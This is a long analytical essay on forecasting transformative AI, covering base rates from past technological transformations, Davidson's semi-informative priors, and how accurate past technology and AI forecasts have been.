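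AI Impacts' rate of about 0.1% a year is for large, sudden gains in performance, some of which changed society very little. A forecast of transformative AI needs a base rate drawn from events that changed how people live.

### Two revolutions or two dozen technologies

The narrowest class, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *production revolutions*, has two members: farming and industry. Farming turned bands of hunter-gatherers into large settled societies, and industrialisation sharply changed the course of health, income, energy use and military power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity and the internal combustion engine transformed much of daily life, but that neither changed these measures as much on its own.

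A much wider class consists of *general-purpose technologies*. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar defined these in *Economic Transformations* (2005). Such a technology starts with a lot of room for improvement. It eventually comes into wide use, has many uses, and has many *spillovers*, meaning effects on other technologies and industries. They listed 24 since farming began:

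| Period | Technologies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 CE | domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 |
| 1 to 1700 | waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 3 |
| 1700 to 1900 | steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 6 |
| 1900 to 2000 | motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
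| After 2000 | nanotechnology (a forecast) | 1 |

Over about 11,000 years, transformative technologies arrived on average once every 460 years, which implies roughly a 20% chance of another in the next century. But 13 of them arrived between about 1780 and 2000. Counting only from 1780 to today, the average is one every 19 years, which implies a chance above 99%.

Some entries fit the definition only on a generous reading. Few people could read for most of the history of writing, so writing meets the requirement of wide use only if that means use in many parts of the economy rather than by most of the population. Tax collectors, merchants, courts and priests all depended on it. Printing has only one use, copying text and pictures, and qualifies mainly because of its spillovers to every field that people could learn from books. Paper has more uses than printing and made cheap printed books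 possible, but it isn't on the list.

The internet meets all four criteria, but it may not be a separate technology, since it consists of computers exchanging data. The same doubt applies to the railway, which began as a use of the steam engine, and to the motor vehicle and the aeroplane, which both relied on the internal combustion engine. Merging these related technologies, and counting the factory system, mass production and lean production as one line of development, reduces the 13 modern entries to six, or one every 41 years on average. At that rate, the chance of another within a century is still about 90%.

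The wide class therefore gives a high probability however one treats the hard cases, but the prediction is modest. A technology can be general-purpose without coming anywhere near Cotra's threshold of a tenfold rise in growth. Many economists already consider AI a general-purpose technology. Electricity and computers were also general-purpose technologies, and neither changed the US growth rate for long.

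### Two transformations on four clocks

The narrow class matches the definition of transformative AI better, but it has only two events, and a forecaster still has to decide what to divide them by. If transformations arrive at random at a constant average rate, then

chance of at least one = 1 − e<sup>−*m*</sup>

where *m* is the average number to expect in the next century. To find *m*, divide two by the total amount of something in the past, then multiply by the amount of it still to come this century. That something could be years, but it could also be people's lives or economic growth.

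The number of *person-years* in a period is the sum of the population in each year. The population estimates that Kremer used imply about 0.6 trillion person-years between 300,000 years ago and the beginning of farming, 0.75 trillion from then until 1800, and 0.6 trillion since, or about 2 trillion altogether. An average population of 10 billion would add another trillion over the next century.

World output has doubled about 18 times over the same period. Population grew from perhaps 1 million to 4 million before farming, which accounts for two doublings if income stayed at subsistence. The other 16 come from Roodman's series and recent growth. At 3% annual growth, output would double 4.3 more times in the next century.

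| Clock | Total so far | Next century | Expected transformations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |
| Years since just before farming | 12,000 | 100 | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| Person-years lived | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 | 63% |
| Doublings of world output | 18 | 4.3 | 0.48 | 38% |

The same two events give chances that differ almost a thousandfold.

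Counting the years of our species assumes that a year with a few million foragers was as likely to produce a transformation as a year with 8 billion people. If that were true, the chance of both transformations falling within the last 12,000 years would be 0.16%, so the assumption is almost certainly wrong. Starting the count 12,000 years ago hides the problem, because it leaves out the long wait for farming but still includes farming as a transformation. If the count starts just after farming began, it includes one transformation in about 11,500 years, and the chance of another in the next century halves to 0.9%.

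Counting person-years assumes, like Kremer's model, that everybody who has ever lived was equally likely to contribute. This fits the past better. Farming arrived after about 30% of all person-years and industry after about 70%, which is unsurprising if such events happen at a constant rate per person-year. But Bloom and colleagues found that new ideas take more and more research. If each person-year since 1800 counted for only a tenth as much as an earlier one, the chance would drop from 63% to about 13%.

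Counting doublings assumes that a doubling that took thousands of years was as likely to bring a transformation as one that took 20 years. Hanson made a stricter assumption, that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. The result also depends on a forecast of growth. The chance is 27% if growth is 2% a year, and it would be zero if growth stopped. If a transformation greatly accelerated growth, the extra doublings would result from the event the forecaster was trying to predict.

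Even with the right measure of time, two past transformations are too few for a precise estimate. Seeing two is statistically compatible with an average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 over the whole past. If time is measured in person-years, that range implies a chance of between 11% and 97% of a transformation in the next century. These figures cover transformations of any kind, so the chance of one caused by AI must be lower unless AI is the only plausible cause.

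### Laplace's rule

Another approach is to count how long people have tried to build something without succeeding. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, also works for things that have never happened. After *n* failed attempts,

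chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

The 2 comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, to represent complete ignorance at the start.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AI became a research field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 researchers had worked for 64 years without achieving AGI. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

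Davidson rejected this result because the rule's starting probabilities for 1956 are too high. It gives AI's founders a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each month counts as an attempt, instead of each year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Anyone who has watched an ambitious research project would have started with a much lower probability.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

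A *prior* is the probability that someone assigns before looking at particular evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do. His version of the rule is

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

Here *f* is the chance of success on the first attempt, and *v* sets how slowly failures lower the chance of success on later attempts. Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. Davidson kept *v* at or near 1 because much lower values gave failures too much weight and much higher values gave them too little. The other two inputs are the date the attempts began and what counts as an attempt.

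The first-attempt chance matters most, and he used four reference classes to estimate it:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious research field | above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 |
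| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 |

The first row is based on 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years, and Davidson tried to adjust for the failed projects that such a list leaves out. The third row assumes that there have been two past transformations and that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. A constant annual chance of 1 in 130 would give a 54% chance over a century, close to the figures for person-years and doublings. Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and chose 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

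If the chance of developing AGI was 1 in 300 in the first year and 64 years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%. The 2036 estimate rises to 8% if each 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI counts as an attempt, instead of each year, because AI research was growing much faster than research in general. It rises to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system counts as an attempt. Davidson combined the three approaches, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100.

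The estimate depends on how the years before 1956 are counted. If people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, and every year since 5000 BC counts as a failed attempt, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. Davidson argued that an ancient year should count for less because it saw far less progress than a modern one. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

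His most useful result is that the often-cited decades of failed attempts to build AGI need not lower a forecast much. If the yearly chance of success starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364. Those failures are strong evidence against an expectation of quick success, but would hardly surprise someone who expected the work to take centuries. A very low forecast must therefore come from believing that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, which needs its own argument.

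### Objections to the priors

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's guide to the model, called the approach useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" to which one could assign a sensible probability. The model does oddly imply that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, these versions gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both gave the same probability for the first century.

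That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. In an example that starts from Laplace's rule, the chance by 2036 is 20% if one breakthrough is missing, but 0.8% if three independent ones are. Davidson called independence an aggressive assumption, because it means that even solving a long run of problems gives no reason to expect the rest to be easy. Still, the example shows that knowledge about AI itself can easily outweigh the prior.

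Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, drastically longer lives and other ambitious goals. Davidson had already considered this. He supposed that researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in a decade. The upper limit of 1 in 100 comes from these assumptions. It is only as reliable as the guess that there are ten such projects, and he put little weight on the exact number.

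### What AI systems have shown since 2021

Davidson's prior now gives a lower probability of AGI by 2036 than when he published it. He calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The model counts those years as failures to develop AGI, even though AI improved greatly during them.

Davidson's most cautious assumption about spending in his model was that developers would spend $100 million on the largest training run by 2036. Spending has already passed that level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was $1 billion, and his high estimate was $100 billion. In the model, faster spending increases both the number of attempts before 2036 and the number that have already failed.

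How much the prior still matters depends on how strongly recent progress points to AGI. A probability of 4.6% means odds of about 1 to 21. If the AI systems of 2026 are ten times as likely to exist in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, the odds become 10 to 21, which is a probability of 32%. If they are twenty times as likely, the probability is 49%. For someone who started at 1%, the same factor of twenty gives only 17%. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers should not count towards this factor, because the prior already includes it.

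Nobody can measure the factor directly, but ten doesn't seem too high. In 2021 Davidson listed scientific research, writing a novel and running a company as things AI was nowhere near doing. AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, which is a large part of one kind of scientific research. They have shown much less ability at work that takes months of experiments or depends on managing people.

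Many forecasters already give such evidence more weight than any base rate. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. Another year without success would have moved Davidson's estimate slightly in the other direction. The blog essay *My AI Opinions* uses the outside view only as one reason to leave some probability for dates after 2045. Giving the prior this little weight seems about right for the next decade, but it deserves more for the second half of the century, when today's methods may no longer be producing progress.

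### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky used Davidson's prior in his argument about the burden of proof. He thinks that when people find a claim too wild, they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look improbable. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what sets the company apart from others with the same ambition. The comparison provides a prior that evidence has to overcome.

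Karnofsky compared his claim that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history with the chance for a century picked at random. If humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, that chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He argued that this century should not be treated as a random pick, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and AI research is less than a century old. He thought it reasonable to expect a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He acknowledged that this was still about a hundred times too low to support his claim.

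The claim that transformative AI will arrive this century needs much less evidence than the claim that this century is the most important in history. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, while Davidson's prior was 20%. Moving from Davidson's prior to Karnofsky's estimate takes evidence that is eight times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2100 as if it won't. A century could easily include an AI revolution as large as the industrial one without being the most important in history, so doubts about the stronger claim don't carry over to the weaker one.

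Karnofsky's argument from unusual times works only if transformations depend on the number of people or the amount of growth, rather than on the passing of years. An unusually populous and productive century would then be unusually likely to contain one. The timing of farming and industry is strong evidence against a constant chance per year, so Karnofsky is right to reject the tiny probabilities that this assumption produces.

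His other point, that today's growth can't continue for more than about 80 centuries, adds very little. Growth has to change within that time, but if every century is equally likely, the chance that it changes in this one is a little over 1%. The change could also be a slowdown.

Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society have to defend three assumptions: that intelligence without a biological brain is possible and recognisable, that very long stretches of history are a sound basis for prediction, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. To explain the third, they compare how fast innovations multiply with how fast *bottlenecks* do, meaning the problems that hold back further progress. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, advances steadily if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations multiply faster. They think that evidence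 can't settle any of these assumptions.

The four clocks support their point that the estimate depends on the time frame. Choosing 300,000 years rather than 12,000 changes the estimated frequency of transformative technologies 25-fold, and the dates alone don't determine which period to use. Anyone who forecasts a transformation from the long record alone is therefore relying on a view of what drives history.

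But a forecast of transformative AI doesn't need all three assumptions. A forecast based on what AI systems can do doesn't need to go back to the Stone Age, and progress could lead to transformative AI whether it is steady or accelerating. It also doesn't matter whether machines are truly intelligent if they can do the work, and people can check whether they can. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that AI trained on human behaviour will only copy it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that this is not a general limit.

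Their demand is fair for what they call "strong" forecasts, which treat the transformation as inevitable. It is too high for someone who gives a probability of 20% or 50%, because they only have to think the assumptions may well be true. Sceptics who are 99% sure that no transformation will come this century also need an assumption. They have to believe either that calendar years are the right measure of how often transformations arrive, which fits the past badly, or that something has made transformations much rarer than they used to be.

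## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Some forecasts based on past patterns have failed badly. Adams expected thought to reach its limit in 1921, and von Foerster's formula predicted that population would become infinite in November 2026. But people remember the worst failures best, so a fair test has to score a large set of forecasts, including unremarkable ones.

The accuracy of long-range technology forecasts has depended heavily on what people were trying to predict. Forecasters have done best at extending trends that people had already measured for years, such as the price of solar panels. Those forecasts have given useful numbers for about ten years ahead and usually the right direction for about twenty. Forecasters have done much worse at predicting when a particular invention would arrive, except in computing, and even worse at predicting how inventions would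 affect society.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers now also use the name for any cost that falls at a constant percentage rate:

cost in year *t* = starting cost × e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

Solar modules have had an *r* of about 0.10 since 1980, which halves the cost every seven years. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying what aeroplanes cost to build. In his rule, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made, whatever the date:

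cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made so far)<sup>−*w*</sup>

If *w* is 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast while total production grows exponentially. If production grows at the rate *g*, cost under Wright's law falls at the constant rate *w* × *g*, as it would under Moore's law. Solar production has doubled about every three years, so a 10% fall in cost each year amounts to a fall of about a quarter per doubling. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If manufacturers doubled that rate, costs would fall twice as fast under Wright's law but no faster under Moore's.

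Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, even though the test supplied it with later production figures that a real forecaster would have to guess.

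One formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Anyone who chooses between growth curves by how closely they match history, as Hanson and Roodman did, risks choosing one that forecasts poorly.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss. They treated cost as falling at a steady average rate with a random shock each year, and nothing undoes the shocks later. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

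*K*<sup>2</sup> × (τ + τ<sup>2</sup> ÷ *m*)

*K* is the size of a typical yearly shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from small errors in the estimated trend, and it exceeds the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the past data. Farmer and Lafond tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as expected but were larger, because bad years tend to follow bad years, and allowing for this nearly doubles the variance.

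For solar modules, *K* was 0.15 and *m* was 33, and a module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead, so the formula gives

0.15<sup>2</sup> × (17 + 17<sup>2</sup> ÷ 33) ≈ 0.58

The allowance for runs of bad years raises this to about 1.07, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.03. Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale mean multiplying or dividing the central forecast by e<sup>2.06</sup>, or about 8. The same calculation for three dates gives these prices in 2013 dollars:

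| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The forecast gave only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, but the size of the fall was uncertain, since the top of the 2030 range was about 60 times the bottom. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 cents in 2013 money. That was around a quarter of the central forecast but still inside the range, and a glut of modules explains some of the gap.

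Forecasts for other energy technologies have also been too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six technologies in which expert judgement and both laws predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. But Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were slightly too optimistic at horizons beyond 11 years, so making forecasts more optimistic is not a reliable correction. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were also too low by a factor of about three.

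Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster in 1975 would not have known which ones to drop. Their results therefore apply to technologies that are already improving steadily, and are of little use for predicting whether a new one will start improving.

Fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology with an *r* of 0.5 has a *K* of about 0.4. For such a technology, a ten-year forecast based on ten years of data could be wrong by a factor of more than 100 in either direction, nearly as large as the predicted improvement. Many trends in AI are at least this fast and go back no more than ten years.

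### Lists of coming inventions

Cost trends cannot show which new inventions are coming. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded the list on a five-point scale and judged about 45% of it accurate. Forecasts of widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes scored well, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored badly.

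Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of inventions in computing and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field got above about 50%. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Their best predictions therefore relied on the kind of trend that Moore's law describes. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* criticises *MIT Technology Review*'s poor forecasts of breakthroughs and similarly suggests watching for components that improve rapidly over decades.

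Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that called these innovations very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether Kahn and Wiener meant something weaker, but their second list, of "less likely" innovations, has chances that work out at between 17% and 83%. Each of the first hundred should therefore have had a chance above 83%, yet fewer than half came true.

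Two later studies seem to contradict each other. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020, and their average score was 76%.

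Much of the gap comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 was correct only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by 2020 anywhere in the world, even as a tested prototype. If the technology arrived in 2005, the same forecast would fail Fye's test but pass Kott and Perconti's. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

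Kott and Perconti's score is generous in other ways. They left out statements too vague to judge, although they also made the test stricter by turning "possible if research goes well" into "will be available". Their list pooled five sources, including a novel, and contained opposite forecasts about whether aircraft would carry powerful lasers, so 76% is not any one forecaster's record. They also didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. Missing an invention could matter more than a false alarm to someone worried about a transformation.

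Their results do support Albright's finding about computing. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later led a larger study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Open Philanthropy commissioned it to find out whether such forecasting is feasible, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from. Old forecasts rarely include probabilities, and no one recorded how obvious they seemed at the time, so a 45% success rate could be excellent if the predictions were surprising or poor if they were safe.

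### Why graders disagree about futurists

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted forecasters who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and the firm Arb Research graded predictions from their non-fiction, mostly for 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky left out the ambiguous results and near misses. A stricter grader could count them as failures:

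| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Vague wording is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in the average for the same author. Some of the predictions it marked right were only that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict. Others were that a trend already under way would continue. A harsh grader would throw out the "may well" predictions and give little credit for the ones about existing trends.

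Graders can disagree widely about Kurzweil's record, with scores for one published list of his predictions ranging from 7% to 86%. Volunteers who graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false, and *Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that he was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own record. Volunteers found 52% of his predictions for 2019 flatly false. Counting "weakly true" as a success makes a large difference when someone predicts a specific product by a specific year.

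Karnofsky argues that even a mediocre record would be enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously, and that today's forecasters put in much more work than the novelists did. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the long-run future is completely unpredictable. But a hit rate for a mix of easy and hard predictions doesn't apply to the boldest of them. On predictions that Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. The extra work might not help much either. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

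### Forecasts of AI

Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked AI researchers about the future of their field in three large surveys. They asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and in a separate question when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the median dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
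|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. Its dates for the automation of all tasks and of all occupations are 69 years apart, although occupations are made up of tasks. The wording of the question therefore matters more than the widely noticed 13-year shift towards earlier dates. Answers this unstable are weak evidence of when anything will happen, though the shift does show that progress surprised many researchers.

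None of those dates has arrived, but the 2016 survey also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts are now possible to check:

| Task | Median date in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | chatbots could by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | AI beat the top human score on a past paper in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for leading mathematics journals | about 2060 | AI settled famous open problems in 2026, though people mostly chose the problems |
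| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | about 2022 | robots still could not in 2022 |

Researchers expected advances in mathematics to take decades longer than they did, and they were somewhat too optimistic about laundry. Albright and Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information were more accurate than forecasts about physical things. These results only partly fit that pattern, because the forecasts about mathematics were inaccurate.

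Later forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were also too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI specialists gave it a 8.6% chance on average, and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. One unlikely event does not show that a probability was wrong, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on other AI tests. The unsolved problems that AI settled in 2026 were far harder than any in the Olympiad.

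In software, forecasters could extend a measured trend. METR estimates how long programming tasks that AI completes half the time would take a skilled human. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to about 50 minutes. At that rate it would have reached about two hours by November. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was nearly five hours. The trend was far more accurate than the surveys, but after nine months its prediction was still too low by a factor of more than two. OpenAI's pretraining loss then departed from its own trend in early 2026.

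Less precise predictions about software are harder to grade. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code he meant. He later said this had come true at Anthropic. It had not at most software companies.

### Predicting what technology will do

Wise compared American predictions from 1890 to 1940 with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true by the 1970s, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The three science fiction writers show the same difference. Arb labelled each prediction according to whether it concerned only what technology could do, or also how it would affect the economy or culture. Leaving out the ambiguous ones gives:

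| Author | Technology alone | Technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |

The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but all three did worse when they had to predict how people would respond. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists, who do much more than read images. Someone making a forecast based on how well AI writes code could just as easily have missed the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released.

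Transformative AI is especially hard to forecast because both common definitions define it by its effect. Forecasting when Cotra's tenfold rise in growth will occur requires predicting what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, and how the world economy will respond. Good data on computing costs or task lengths help with the first prediction and to some extent the second, but much less with the third, where forecasters have the weakest record.
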